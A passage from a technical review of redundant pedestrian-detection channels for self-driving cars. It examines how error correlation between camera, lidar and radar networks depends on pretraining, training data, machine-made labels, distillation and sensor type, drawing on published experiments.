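| Handwritten letters (EMNIST) | Same | 0.71 | 91.2% | 6.5% |
| Handwritten letters (EMNIST) | Separate | 0.57–0.58 | 89.7% | 6.4% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | Same | 0.73–0.74 | 72.2% | 23% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | Separate | 0.65–0.66 | 66.2% | 26% |

The last column follows from the two before it if both networks in a pair are equally accurate.

Training on separate images was the only change that clearly lowered ρ. Changing the architecture or the initial weights moved ρ by about 0.01 at most, but the alternatives tested were similar. One architecture had just one more layer than the other, and the two ways of drawing the initial weights were variants of one method. Architecture did matter in the ImageNet comparison by Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues, which is better evidence because it compared a ResNet-50 with a transformer.

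With separate data, accuracy fell along with ρ, so joint failures barely changed on the letters and increased on the photographs. The fall in accuracy is puzzling because Gottschalk and colleagues write that every network learned from only half of the training data, to keep the comparison fair. Two networks with different halves should be as accurate as two with the same half. If the networks with separate images actually saw fewer images, weaker training may explain some of the fall in ρ.

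These networks had two or three convolutional layers and processed images about 30 pixels wide, so the values of ρ don't apply to pedestrian detectors. The credit and census models of Bommasani and colleagues support the direction of the effect, although in several cases separate samples left shared failures unchanged or increased them.

Gottschalk and colleagues also tried to reduce the correlation by training two networks together, with a penalty that grows when one network gives a high probability to the other's wrong answer. In a yes-or-no detector, this amounts to giving each network's failures extra weight in the other's training. On the letters, a mild penalty lowered ρ from about 0.7 to about 0.5 and raised the accuracy of the combined answer by almost one percentage point, from about 93.5%. A heavy penalty lowered ρ below 0.3, but average accuracy fell from over 91% to about 72%.

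At least one of the five networks was right on 96% of the letters after ordinary training and on 97% with the best penalty. For independent networks of the same accuracy, the figure would have been close to 100%.

### Pairing a from-scratch channel with a pretrained one

Only one channel in this design is trained from scratch, so experiments with two such channels are indirect evidence, including the face experiment in which models trained from scratch shared the most failures. Bommasani and colleagues suspect that the face dataset was the common cause of those failures. If so, a from-scratch model might have shared fewer failures with a model based on CLIP, but they did not report such mixed pairs.

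Training time may also have contributed. Every model in that experiment made ten passes through the data, and the from-scratch models used the same large transformer architecture as CLIP. Ten passes may be enough to adapt a pretrained network but too few to train a large transformer from random weights, and undertrained networks may all rely on the same crude cues.

Neyshabur and colleagues counted the shared mistakes of mixed pairs. The table gives their results for clip art, with ρ and the percentages calculated from the published counts and accuracies.

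| Pair of ResNet-50 networks | ρ | Both wrong | First network's failures that the second catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two fine-tuned copies | 0.79 | 21.5% | 16% |
| One fine-tuned, one from scratch | 0.53 | 22.1% | 14% |
| Two from scratch | 0.77 | 36.4% | 13% |

Replacing a fine-tuned copy with a network trained from scratch cut ρ by a third, but the pair failed together slightly more often. The from-scratch network was right on 58% of the images, compared with 74% for the fine-tuned one. With error rates that far apart, ρ can't exceed 0.69, so most of the drop in ρ comes from the second network being less accurate. Neyshabur and colleagues also found that the images only the from-scratch network got right were mostly ambiguous, while those only the fine-tuned network got right included many easy ones.

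The result was better on chest X-rays, where the two kinds of network were closer in accuracy. Across five diseases, the from-scratch network made only about 2.5% more mistakes than the fine-tuned one. It caught 25% of the fine-tuned network's mistakes, while a second fine-tuned copy caught 20%. The mixed pair had about 6% fewer shared mistakes in total, but more for one disease.

The X-ray networks also illustrate that feature similarity is a poor guide to shared failures. The CKA similarity between the fine-tuned and from-scratch networks was at most about 0.08 in any block of layers, but the from-scratch network still repeated three-quarters of the fine-tuned network's mistakes.

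A from-scratch channel therefore has to be accurate enough for its lower correlation to pay off. When errors are rare and ρ is much larger than the error rates, the joint failure probability of two channels is roughly $\rho\sqrt{p_1p_2}$. Let $p_1$ be the error rate of the pretrained channel and of a second copy of it, and $p_2$ that of the from-scratch channel. Replacing the copy with the from-scratch channel reduces joint failures only if

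$$\rho_{\text{scratch}} < \rho_{\text{copy}}\sqrt{\frac{p_1}{p_2}}$$

A from-scratch channel that fails four times as often as the copy reduces shared failures only if its correlation with the pretrained channel is less than half the copy's.

### What it costs in labels and training time

He, Girshick and Dollár (*Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training*, 2018) challenged the belief that good object detectors need pretraining. They trained the same detector on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with labelled objects, starting from either ImageNet weights or random weights. They scored it by average precision (AP), which runs from 0 to 100 and falls with both missed objects and false alarms.

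| Labelled photographs | AP with pretraining | AP from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| 118,000 | 41.1 | 41.3 |
| 35,000 | 36.3 | 36.3 |
| 10,000 | 26.0 | 25.9 |
| 3,500 | 16.0 | 9.3 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.5 |

A detector trained from scratch matched a pretrained one with at least 10,000 training photographs, but fell far behind with fewer. At 1,000 photographs, retuning its training settings raised its score only to 5.4.

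Training from scratch also took longer. On the full dataset, the pretrained detector was close to its best after 180,000 training steps, when the from-scratch detector was still at 36.8. The from-scratch detector needed up to 540,000 steps to catch up. With 10,000 photographs, it needed 220,000 steps, compared with 60,000 for the pretrained one. Kaiming He and colleagues point out that pretraining takes time too, and that the from-scratch detector sees fewer images in total when the ImageNet stage is counted.

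On PASCAL VOC, another detection dataset, 15,000 photographs were not enough for a detector trained from scratch to match a pretrained one. It scored 77.6, compared with 82.7 for the pretrained detector. He and colleagues suspect the reason is that VOC photographs have only 2.3 labelled objects on average, compared with about seven in COCO. A driving project should therefore count its labelled pedestrians as well as its frames.

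In *Rethinking Pre-training and Self-training* (2020), Zoph, Ghiasi and colleagues repeated the comparison with a stronger network and heavier data augmentation (random cropping, resizing and distortion of the training images). The detector trained from scratch scored higher than the pretrained one with all of COCO (44.3 AP to 43.3) and with half of it (39.6 to 38.8). With a fifth, about 24,000 photographs, the pretrained detector scored higher (33.3 to 30.7), and a better checkpoint, made with 300 million extra unlabelled images, reached 35.9. Fine-tuning was 1.3 to 8 times faster than training from scratch.

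He and colleagues had found no such gap at 10,000 photographs, so the point at which training from scratch becomes competitive depends on the network, the augmentation and the checkpoint used for comparison. ImageNet checkpoints are also a weaker baseline than today's backbones. In *DINOv3* (2025), a frozen self-supervised backbone with a trained decoder equalled the best published result on ADE20K, a standard test of labelling every pixel in a photograph. *Geometry-Grounded Unified 3D Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes general-purpose pretrained backbones as common in camera-based driving systems, but notes that their pretraining emphasizes appearance in flat images over real distances.

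Medical imaging is more favourable to training from scratch. The usual baseline is nnU-Net, which outlines organs and tumours and normally starts from random weights. In *Does DINOv3 Set a New Medical Vision Standard?* (2025), nnU-Net beat the best lightly adapted DINOv3 model on all ten 3D tasks, by about 3 to 12 points on a 100-point scale of overlap with the true outline. In *MedDINOv3* (2025), nnU-Net scored 2 to 9 points higher than another DINOv3-based network on four datasets. But with further pretraining on medical images and an improved architecture, DINOv3 beat nnU-Net by 2.6 and 5.5 points on two organ datasets and roughly tied with it on two tumour datasets. A medical team may therefore lose little accuracy by training from scratch, but this may not hold for street photographs, which look much more like the images that general backbones learn from.

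*Vernata* (2026) compared a lidar segmentation network trained from scratch with a linear head on self-supervised features. With 23,691 training samples, the from-scratch network led by 11.2 points of average overlap. Its lead shrank to 1.5 points with 6,501 samples, and it fell 2.5 points behind with 220. The comparison favours training from scratch when labels are plentiful, because that network's decoder had 7.5 million trainable parameters and the linear head had at most 37,000.

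All these scores are averages over many objects or pixels. A from-scratch channel could match a pretrained one on average and still be worse at recognizing people on crutches or in unusual clothing, because the project may have only a few dozen labelled examples of them. It may also do worse in bad weather. In the simulated driving tests by Jones and colleagues, the from-scratch agent handled bad weather far worse than the one with a frozen DINOv2.

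### Pretraining on the project's own data

A project with test vehicles can record far more video than it can afford to label. It can initialise the channel with random weights, pretrain it on these recordings with a self-supervised objective, and then fine-tune it on its labelled data. Training still uses no outside weights or images, and the channel needn't learn every feature from labelled examples.

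The best evidence on how such a channel fails comes from language models. In *Downstream Datasets Make Surprisingly Good Pretraining Corpora*, Krishna, Garg and colleagues (2022) pretrained small ELECTRA models only on the target task's training texts, then fine-tuned them on the same texts with labels, a method they call self-pretraining. ELECTRA learns by detecting which words in a text another network has replaced. They compared these models with an off-the-shelf ELECTRA pretrained on Wikipedia and books, roughly 10 to 500 times more text.

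The self-pretrained models did better than the off-the-shelf models on seven of ten datasets. Without pretraining, the same network did much worse. On PAWS, which tests whether two similar sentences mean the same thing, it scored 50%, no better than guessing, while both pretrained models scored above 97%.

Krishna and colleagues also measured error inconsistency. The table shows how often both models were wrong, calculated from that measure and their published accuracies. The calculation assumes that every fine-tuned copy was as accurate as the model whose accuracy the paper reported.

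| Task | Both wrong, two off-the-shelf copies | Both wrong, off-the-shelf and self-pretrained | Failures a second copy catches | Failures the self-pretrained model catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 7.0% | 5.0% | 27% | 48% |
| Whether one sentence implies another (MNLI) | 14.5% | 12.3% | 18% | 31% |
| Similar sentences (PAWS) | 2.1% | 1.6% | 24% | 43% |
| News topics (AGNews) | 4.5% | 4.0% | 28% | 37% |
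| Product reviews (Amazon) | 3.1% | 2.6% | 20% | 34% |
| Question topics (Yahoo) | 32.7% | 30.3% | 8% | 14% |

The mixed pair failed together less often than two copies of either kind on all eight datasets compared this way. This held on MNLI even though the self-pretrained model was almost four percentage points less accurate than the off-the-shelf one. On QQP, ρ fell from about 0.70 to 0.48, which is still far from independence. If the two models failed independently, both would be wrong on only 0.9% of the questions.

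Averaging the two models' confidence brought little of this benefit, because the model that was right was often the less confident one. The mixed pair's combined answers were noticeably more accurate than those of two self-pretrained copies only on QQP, at 91.6% compared with 90.9%. This limitation matters less for a car that brakes if either channel reports a pedestrian, because the car doesn't average the channels' confidence.

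This experiment is closer to the design discussed here than the others are, because only one of the two models descends from public pretrained weights and they are about equally accurate. The models shared an architecture, a pretraining objective and the labels, so the gain must come from the different pretraining text or the different random starts. Testing a second off-the-shelf model pretrained from another seed would have shown which. The models were small, and Krishna and colleagues warn that larger models and text collections could change the comparison.

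Self-pretraining was less successful on tasks that need more than one label per text, such as finding the answer to a question in a passage, where it gave about 40 to 80% of the improvement from ordinary pretraining. A pedestrian detector also has a complex output, but Krishna and colleagues cite earlier work on images in which pretraining on the target dataset alone matched ImageNet pretraining for detection and segmentation.

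Recent results from sensors other than cameras suggest that pretraining on the right kind of data recovers much of the accuracy lost by starting from random weights. In *GhostPoint* (2026), a lidar network first learned to fill in the parts of objects that the sensor could not detect. After fine-tuning, it scored 67.5 on nuScenes, a driving dataset, which was 3.7 points above the supervised baseline. *Data-Efficient ConvNeXt Pretraining for High-Resolution Sentinel-1 GRD SAR Representation Learning* (2026) tested self-supervised pretraining on satellite radar images. The pretrained networks, using 10 to 50% of the labels depending on the task, matched randomly initialized networks trained on all of them.

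A project can also pretrain on its own simulated data. *Machine Learning for Charge State Characterization of Isolated Double Quantum Dots* (2026) did this for a network that reads measurements from tiny electronic devices. With all the hand-labelled data, a network trained from scratch was slightly more accurate than the pretrained one (96.4% vs. 95.3%). With 5% of the labels, the pretrained network reached 90.9% accuracy, compared with 32.1% for the one trained from scratch. The second channel should not learn from the same simulator, because errors in how the simulator renders pedestrians could affect both channels.

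Self-pretraining does not help a channel handle scenes that the project's vehicles never encountered. The channel also inherits the blind spots of its pretraining objective, so if a team pairs DINOv2 with a small DINO-style network trained on its own video, both channels may have the same difficulty with distant pedestrians.

### How machine-made labels bring the dependence back

A channel trained from scratch can still learn a pretrained model's mistakes if that model labels its training data, even though the channel inherits none of the model's weights. A team short of labels will be tempted to use a good pretrained model this way.

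Zoph and colleagues describe the standard procedure, called self-training. A teacher network learns from the labelled images and then labels a large unlabelled collection. A student network learns from both sets. In their experiments with detectors that started from random weights, self-training raised AP by 1.3 points with all of COCO and by 3.4 with a fifth of it. This makes the method attractive when labelled images are scarce, which is when training from scratch is weakest.

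Suppose a project has recorded 100,000 pedestrians, of whom 1,000 wear dark clothes at night, and the pretrained channel misses all 1,000. Annotators label a random tenth of the pedestrians, including 100 of those in dark clothes, and the pretrained channel labels the rest. The from-scratch channel is then trained on 100 examples in which a pedestrian in dark clothes is marked and 900 in which one is left unmarked. If it were trained on the human labels alone, it would have fewer examples but no wrong ones. Adding more machine-labelled video increases the proportion of these pedestrians who are left unmarked.

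How training handles the teacher's low-confidence predictions also matters. For detection, Zoph and colleagues kept only boxes that the teacher scored at 0.5 or higher. A pedestrian scored at 0.4 therefore gets no box, and a detector normally learns to treat anything without a box as background. For segmentation, they excluded low-scoring pixels from the student's training, so uncertain predictions did not become wrong labels. Excluding the areas inside low-scoring boxes would protect a detector in a similar way, but it can't help with people the teacher missed completely.

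Their students also started from the teacher's weights, to save training time. In a redundant system, that would make the separate channel a fine-tuned copy. It is safer to train the teacher from scratch on the project's human labels and start the student from new random weights. The student may still repeat its teacher's mistakes, but those mistakes don't come from the public checkpoint in the other channel.

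Distillation passes on more than ordinary labels do, because the student also copies the teacher's confidence or features. It is common in driving research. For example, *LeAD-M3D* (Meier, Michel and colleagues, 2025) uses it to train a fast detector that locates objects in 3D from a single camera. *Bridging Perspectives* (2025) describes several ways driving systems use DINOv2, from freezing it as the image backbone to training other networks to reproduce its features. It also mentions lidar networks that use these features. A channel trained from random weights with a DINOv2 teacher is therefore a poor partner for one with a DINOv2 backbone.

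A pretrained model can also introduce dependence less obviously, by helping to prepare the training data. If the model selects which frames to label, it may leave out scenes it handles poorly. If it draws boxes for annotators to correct, the annotators may overlook people it missed. The channel's lineage record should therefore list every model that selected or labelled its training data.

Machine-made labels in the test set can distort the measurement of joint failures. Gottschalk and colleagues mention using a strong network to produce reference answers for testing, since people can't label enough frames. If that network misses the same pedestrian as both channels, the test marks both channels correct. They suggest comparing the channels' disagreements with the network to their real errors on a smaller set with true labels.

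Wrong labels can also make channels look more alike than they are. In the X-ray experiment by Neyshabur and colleagues, a program produced both the training and test labels by reading radiologists' reports. When the program misread a report and two networks both gave the right diagnosis, that counted as a shared mistake.

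## Giving the channels different sensors

If both channels use the same camera, low sun can hide a pedestrian from both, however differently their networks were trained. A different kind of sensor gives the second channel different raw data. It also makes the two networks less likely to start from the same pretrained weights, because a network for lidar or radar data can't load an image checkpoint without some adaptation.

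### What camera, lidar and radar measure

A camera records how much light of each colour arrives from each direction. It captures fine detail but doesn't measure distance, which the software has to estimate from geometry.

A lidar sends out laser pulses and usually times their echoes. If an echo comes back after time t, the object is at distance

$$d = \frac{ct}{2}$$

where c is the speed of light. An echo from 100 metres away takes about 0.67 microseconds. The result is a cloud of points in three dimensions, which gets thinner with distance. Because the pulses leave at fixed angles, the number that land on a pedestrian falls with the square of the distance, so someone who reflects 400 pulses at 10 metres reflects only about 16 at 50.

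Radar uses radio waves, typically at 77 to 79 gigahertz, and measures an object's speed as well as its distance. It measures direction poorly. The angular width of a radar beam, in radians, is roughly the wavelength divided by the width of the antenna. With a wavelength of 4 millimetres and a 10-centimetre antenna, the beam is about 2 metres wide at 50 metres, so a pedestrian and the parked car beside them can appear as one object. *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025) rates the ability to classify objects as very high for cameras, moderate for lidar and low for radar.

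Most of the following table comes from *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*. The row on stationary objects comes from *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025).

| Condition | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darkness | Little or no image | Works | Works |
| Low sun | Glare | Works | Works |
| Fog, heavy rain, snow | Low contrast | Shorter range, fewer points | Mostly works |
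| Dirt or ice on the sensor | Blocked view | Blocked pulses | Weaker signal |
| Highly reflective surroundings | Possible glare | Mostly works | False echoes |
| Stationary object | Works | May blend into the background | May blend into the background |
| Object behind a parked van | Hidden | Hidden | Usually hidden |

Radar works in fog because the droplets are far smaller than its wavelength. The droplets are larger than the wavelengths of visible light and lidar lasers, so they scatter both.

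*CLOCs-R* (2026), which combines camera, radar and lidar, shows how quickly a camera's usefulness can fall with distance. The camera produced a confident, well-placed detection for 97% of real cars within 30 metres, but for only 8% at 100 to 200 metres. Radar added little at that longer range because it returned an echo near 62% of the real cars but also near 39% of the lidar detector's false alarms.

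### Conditions that several sensors share

No sensor can detect a child completely hidden behind a van. Fog weakens both camera and lidar, and mud or slush thrown up by a truck can cover all three sensors. A dark coat at night reflects little light to the camera, and if the fabric also absorbs the laser's wavelength, the lidar gets few echoes.

Radar and lidar may both miss a stopped car, because their software sometimes fails to separate stationary objects from the background. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* uses this example to argue that using sensors that work on different principles can often reduce shared influences but can't entirely remove them. It also notes that rain shortens the sensors' detection range and lengthens the car's stopping distance. Even if two channels lose only a little range, they may lose it when the car needs more.

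Some faults affect several sensors through the hardware. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* cites work on how heat shifts the calibration of both lidar and radar and notes that a lidar's laser can permanently damage a camera's pixels.

A new sensor also doesn't fill gaps in the training drives. A lidar network that was never trained on wheelchair users may still detect something solid in the road. That helps if the car brakes for any obstacle, but it may not if the car brakes only for objects the network classifies as pedestrians.

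### Separate channels and sensor fusion

A car with three kinds of sensor may have fewer than three channels. In early fusion, one network takes in the data from all the sensors and produces one result. The alternative is to give each sensor its own network and combine only the networks' results. Early fusion can be very accurate, but a fault in the shared network affects everything after it. Gottschalk and colleagues note that a team can't use redundancy to reduce the testing of an early-fusion network and has to test the whole system directly.

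Sensors are complementary if each supplies something the others lack, and redundant if each can do the job alone. *Redundant Perception and State Estimation for Reliable Autonomous Racing* (2018) explains that fusing complementary sensors improves accuracy but does not protect against the loss of one. If the camera fails, for example, the system may no longer be able to identify objects. The paper's racing car therefore estimates the position and colour of the track markers twice, once from lidar and once from the camera.

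Many real combinations lie between the two. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) describes "incomplete" redundancy, in which each sensor preserves a different part of the information the car needs. The paper recommends judging redundancy by the capabilities and failure conditions the sensors cover instead of by the number of sensors.

*TransCAR* (2023), for example, found that the radar in nuScenes missed 36% of the cars and 78% of the pedestrians in the training set, mainly because of its narrow vertical field of view, low mounting position and wide beams. Adding this radar to a camera still improved detection considerably. But as a separate pedestrian channel, it could catch at most about 22% of the camera's misses if the two missed pedestrians independently. A radar mounted higher or with finer resolution might do better.

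Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, has proposed one of the clearest separate-channel designs. Its *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) describes one subsystem that uses only cameras and another that uses only radar and lidar. Each builds its own complete model of the surroundings. The company said it was running two fleets of development cars, one for each subsystem, to make sure each could drive alone. In the finished vehicle, the camera subsystem would be the main system and the radar and lidar subsystem would be the backup.

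Radar and lidar both have difficulty with stationary objects, so putting them in one channel keeps the two channels from sharing that weakness.

Mobileye's *True Redundancy*, a product page, says that validating each subsystem takes tens of thousands of hours of data, compared with hundreds of millions for a fused system. This is roughly the saving expected if the two subsystems fail independently. If the car is allowed to fail once in 100 million hours, two independent channels can each fail once in 10,000 hours. But if the correlation between their failures in the same hour is 0.01, each channel can fail only about once in a million hours, and testing it takes about 100 times as long. Mobileye supports its claim by asking how likely an iPhone and an Android phone are to crash at the same time, rather than with a measured correlation.

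*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) makes the same assumption explicitly. It supposes that a camera channel and a radar/lidar channel are each only as good as a human driver, with a crash probability of about 2 in 100,000, and calculates a probability of 4 in 10 billion that both fail. A correlation of 0.01 between their failures would make that probability 500 times higher.

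A system with separate channels also needs a rule for handling disagreement between them. Bloomfield and colleagues describe an experimental golf cart that measured distance with both a stereo camera and a lidar. A majority vote can't settle a conflict between only two measurements, so the cart relied more on the lidar and used the camera as a check. They warn that such an arrangement weakens the benefit of diversity. A car can avoid this problem by braking if either channel reports an obstacle.

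### Different views from the same kind of sensor

Gottschalk and colleagues tested a simple version of the idea using 3D-MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits turned into three-dimensional shapes. They rotated each digit to five fixed angles and flattened each view into a small image. They then trained a separate network to recognize the digits from each angle.

The average error correlation between the networks was about 0.25, compared with about 0.7 for five networks that received identical images of EMNIST letters. The table gives results for networks trained separately, without any penalty for shared errors. Its third row follows from the first two.

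| | Identical images (EMNIST) | Different views (3D-MNIST) |
|---|---|---|
| Average ρ | 0.67 | 0.24 |
| Accuracy of single networks | 91% | 70–82% |
| Two networks both wrong | about 6% | about 11% |
| All five wrong | 4% | 3% |

Two networks with different views failed together more often than two with identical images, because each was much less accurate. With five networks, different views did slightly better than identical images, even though the individual networks were weak. However, if the five networks with different views had failed independently, all five would have been wrong on only about 0.1% of the digits.

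The two datasets are not closely comparable. The letter networks were trained on 60,000 images of 26 letters, and the digit networks on 10,000 images of ten digits. Flattening a rotated digit can also destroy the information needed to recognize it, causing errors specific to one angle. Unequal accuracy lowers the maximum possible ρ, but only to about 0.7 between the most and least accurate of the five digit networks, so it can't explain the whole difference. A fairer test would have trained five networks on the same view of the same digits.

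Penalizing the digit networks for shared errors did not help. The strongest penalty reduced the correlation to 0.15, but it ruined several of the networks, and the share of digits that all five got wrong rose from 3% to 12%. Gottschalk and colleagues caution that their results don't carry over directly to camera, lidar and radar, which differ physically as well as in viewpoint.

Nagao and Machida compared varying the camera view with varying the model in the driving simulator CARLA. They mounted five cameras in a row across the front of a car, 30 centimetres apart, and ran the detector YOLOv8n on each camera's images. They also ran five different detectors on the central camera's images. The table gives the coverage counted by object, which is higher when fewer errors are common to all versions.

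| Number of versions | One detector, several cameras | Several detectors, one camera |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.806 | 0.806 |
| 2 | 0.845 | 0.904 |
| 3 | 0.867 | 0.932 |
| 4 | 0.886 | 0.950 |
| 5 | 0.903 | 0.956 |

Two different detectors on one camera did as well as one detector on five cameras. The share of errors common to all five versions was 9.7% with five cameras and one detector, and 4.4% with five detectors and one camera. Adding cameras while keeping the same weights therefore helped less than adding different models on the same camera.

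The gap is probably too large, however, because Nagao and Machida scored every camera on the objects visible to the central one, which put the outer cameras at a disadvantage. The outer cameras' average precision, on a scale from 0 to 1, was only 0.21 to 0.24, compared with 0.52 for the central camera. Three of the four added detectors, by contrast, were more accurate than YOLOv8n. The experiment also didn't control pretraining, so some of the five detectors may have had related checkpoints or training images, and two of them used the same backbone architecture. The results don't show how much of the gain came from different weights and how much from different architectures.

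Neither experiment changed the type of sensor. Five cameras within 1.2 metres of each other meet the same fog and the same low sun.

### How often camera and lidar detectors miss the same object

Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, come closest to the measurement a safety engineer needs. They ran a camera-only detector, StreamPETR, and a lidar-only detector, TransFusion-L, on the same real driving scenes from nuScenes. For each of 187,544 labelled objects, they recorded whether both detectors found it, only one did, or neither did. They don't report an error correlation, but it can be calculated from their counts.

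| Objects | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss | Both miss if independent | ρ | Camera's misses that lidar catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 53.6% | 39.8% | 31.2% | 21.3% | 0.40 | 42% |
| Cars | 42.6% | 28.3% | 23.0% | 12.1% | 0.49 | 46% |
| Pedestrians | 57.9% | 50.8% | 37.1% | 29.4% | 0.31 | 36% |
| Within 10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% | 0.16 | 72% |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 19.7% | 13.2% | 0.29 | 54% |
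| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 35.2% | 26.6% | 0.36 | 43% |
| Beyond 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 58.3% | 47.9% | 0.51 | 24% |

Camera and lidar detectors clearly don't fail independently. The correlation between their failures (ρ) is 0.40 for all objects together, but it is low at close range, where a miss is most urgent, and the lidar detects nearly three-quarters of the objects the camera misses there. The correlation rises with distance, as the physics would suggest, because a distant object covers few pixels and reflects few laser pulses. Distance is therefore a common cause of failure, and ρ is lower within each of the three nearer distance bands than for all objects together.

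Object size affects which sensor has the advantage, because smaller objects reflect fewer lidar pulses. Only the camera detected 16.8% of traffic cones and 2.9% of trucks. It caught 30% of the cones that lidar missed and 10% of the trucks that lidar missed. On two other driving datasets, KITTI and Waymo, pedestrians were also more likely than cars to be detected only by the camera.

The miss rates include distant and partly hidden objects, and the test was strict about position, so they are less alarming for a car than they look. A detection counted only if, viewed from above, the area its box shared with the true box was more than 0.3 of their combined area. A pedestrian box 70 centimetres long counts as a miss if it is placed about 40 centimetres too far away. This error is typical for a camera, which has to estimate distance, and a braking system could often tolerate it.

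These figures also don't show that a camera is a better partner for the lidar detector than a second lidar network. Two lidar detectors that each missed 39.8% of objects would jointly miss fewer than the mixed pair if their correlation was below 0.64. For comparison, the pairs of ImageNet classifiers that differed only in random start or only in architecture had correlations of 0.76 and 0.60, respectively. In ordinary conditions, a second lidar network might do about as well as the camera. The case for a second sensor depends on conditions such as mud covering the lidar, which hardly affect an average over a dataset.

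Cao and colleagues did not analyse weather or lighting, so their results don't show how the correlation changes in fog or at night. They also used released detectors without varying the pretraining. Both detectors learned from nuScenes labels, so some of the correlation may come from the labels instead of the scenes.

They also counted only misses. *VaLID* (2024) compared the false alarms of camera and lidar detectors on KITTI and found that these differed and sometimes complemented each other. The lidar detectors were more accurate overall but produced many false alarms. To reduce these, *VaLID* checks lidar detections against the camera's. This makes the combined output more precise, but if lidar detections can be rejected based on the camera's output, a pedestrian detected only by the lidar can be dropped from the result.

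No comparable count appears to exist for radar detectors paired with camera or lidar detectors. The nuScenes radar figures show which objects returned an echo, not which ones a trained detector found.

### How image weights get into a lidar channel

Large collections of labelled lidar scans are rarer than those of photographs, so researchers have tried reusing image models for lidar. In *RangeViT*, Ando, Gidaris and colleagues (2023) unroll each lidar scan into a flat picture whose pixels hold measurements such as distance instead of colour. They process this picture with a Vision Transformer pretrained on photographs, replacing the first layers and the output stage and fine-tuning the rest. If the camera channel starts from the same checkpoint, both channels derive from the same pretrained weights even though their sensors differ.

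Distillation gets the image model's knowledge into the lidar network without copying any weights. The car's calibration tells engineers which pixel each laser point falls on. Let f be a frozen image backbone, g the lidar network being trained, and π(i) the pixel for point i. In its simplest form, training then minimizes

$$\sum_i \left\| g(P)_i - f(I)_{\pi(i)} \right\|^2$$

where P is the lidar scan and I the camera image. SLidR, introduced by Sautier, Puy and colleagues in 2022, uses a contrastive version that matches groups of neighbouring pixels with the laser points that fall on them. ScaLR, by Puy, Gidaris and colleagues (2023), trains larger lidar networks to reproduce the features of stronger image backbones such as DINOv2.

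The formula also shows how a blind spot could pass from one sensor's network to the other's. If f gives the same features to a dark coat and the hedge behind it, the loss is lowest when g does too, even though the lidar measured the coat as five metres closer than the hedge. Distillation then trains the lidar network to ignore the difference in distance that would have revealed the pedestrian. Fine-tuning on labelled scans can undo this if they include enough similar cases.

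Copying weights may pass on fewer failures than distillation does. A network that mistakes yellow squares for dogs can't respond to yellow in an image made of distances. A preference for certain shapes could survive the change of sensor, but the inputs differ so much that the same scene need not trigger it in both channels. Distillation, by contrast, trains the lidar network to match its image teacher's features scene by scene. The difference in shared failures is still a prediction, because these papers measure accuracy and label savings, not how often the lidar network fails along with its teacher. To test it, a team could train the lidar channel with and without distillation and count how many of the camera channel's misses each version repeats.

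Labels made from one sensor's data create a similar dependence. If annotators draw boxes only around clusters of laser points, a pedestrian who reflected no pulses gets no box, and the camera network learns the lidar's blind spot. Radar labels are also often transferred from another sensor, because raw radar data is hard for people to read.

Testing with such labels also underestimates the joint failure rate. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 pedestrians, 50 reflect no laser pulses. The lidar channel misses all 50, and the camera channel misses 20 of them. Both channels also miss the same ten of the other 950. The joint failure rate is 30 in 1,000, or 3%, but a test set labelled from lidar alone contains only the 950 and gives about 1%. A team can avoid this by having annotators label people who appear in either sensor's data.

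### Separate encoders inside one network

In *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems*, Kirchner, Purschke and colleagues (2026) propose a compromise between separate channels and early fusion. Each sensor gets its own encoder, a network that turns its data into features. The encoders write into a shared feature space, a transformer combines the features, and decoders turn the result into object positions or driving commands. If one sensor fails, the others should continue to supply useful features. Kirchner and colleagues argue that the encoders' independence parallels the requirement in ISO 26262, the road-vehicle safety standard, that redundant subsystems be free from common cause failures.

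The parallel holds for a fault inside one encoder, provided that the fusion stage can ignore the bad features. It doesn't hold for faults after the encoders, because data from every sensor passes through the same fusion stage and decoders. A wrong weight in those shared parts can remove from the output a pedestrian whom both encoders represented correctly. An encoder that produces wrong features with high confidence is also harder to handle than one that produces nothing, because the fusion stage may rely on those features. Since a channel is defined as a complete path from sensor to output, this design has only one channel.

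The implementation that Kirchner and colleagues describe separates the sensors even less. It projects the lidar points onto the camera's image plane, fills in the gaps to make a dense depth image, and aligns this with the camera image. A single standard Vision Transformer then processes the fused data. Kirchner and colleagues see an advantage in the design's compatibility with existing pretrained vision-language models, which need no changes to their architecture. However, the design reduces independence because both sensors depend on one pretrained backbone and on the calibration between them.

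The paper presents a concept and reports no failure measurements. It leaves to future work both verifying that the representations are independent and testing whether the system keeps working after real failures. Until someone does this, the design is better understood as one fused channel that may tolerate losing a sensor. A team could still pair it with a separate channel.

### What a second sensor costs

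Giving a channel a different sensor means adding the sensor, its wiring and cleaning, and usually a second network that runs on every frame. *All You Need for Object Detection* rates the computing load as high for camera and lidar and low for radar. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) argues that a fully independent channel for something as complex as automatic emergency braking is typically neither economical nor desirable, and that redundancy mostly makes sense for smaller functions within it. Mobileye's plan to develop two complete driving systems is an exception, and the company offsets part of the cost by selling the camera system for driver assistance.

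Each network also needs training data from its own sensor. Three-dimensional bounding boxes can label both sensors' data if the recordings are synchronized, but the shared labels then remain a common cause of failure. Separate labels cost more, and the team still needs a set of synchronized recordings with reliable labels to count joint failures. It may have to record a new set whenever it changes a sensor.

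Some sensors can't do certain jobs. A lidar measures reflections of its own laser, so it can't tell whether a traffic light is red or green. The simulated car in *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (2022) has a lidar and a radar but uses a dedicated telephoto camera for traffic lights. The racing car could estimate the colour of track markers from lidar, probably because differently painted surfaces reflect different amounts of laser light, but that doesn't show which lamp in a traffic light is lit.

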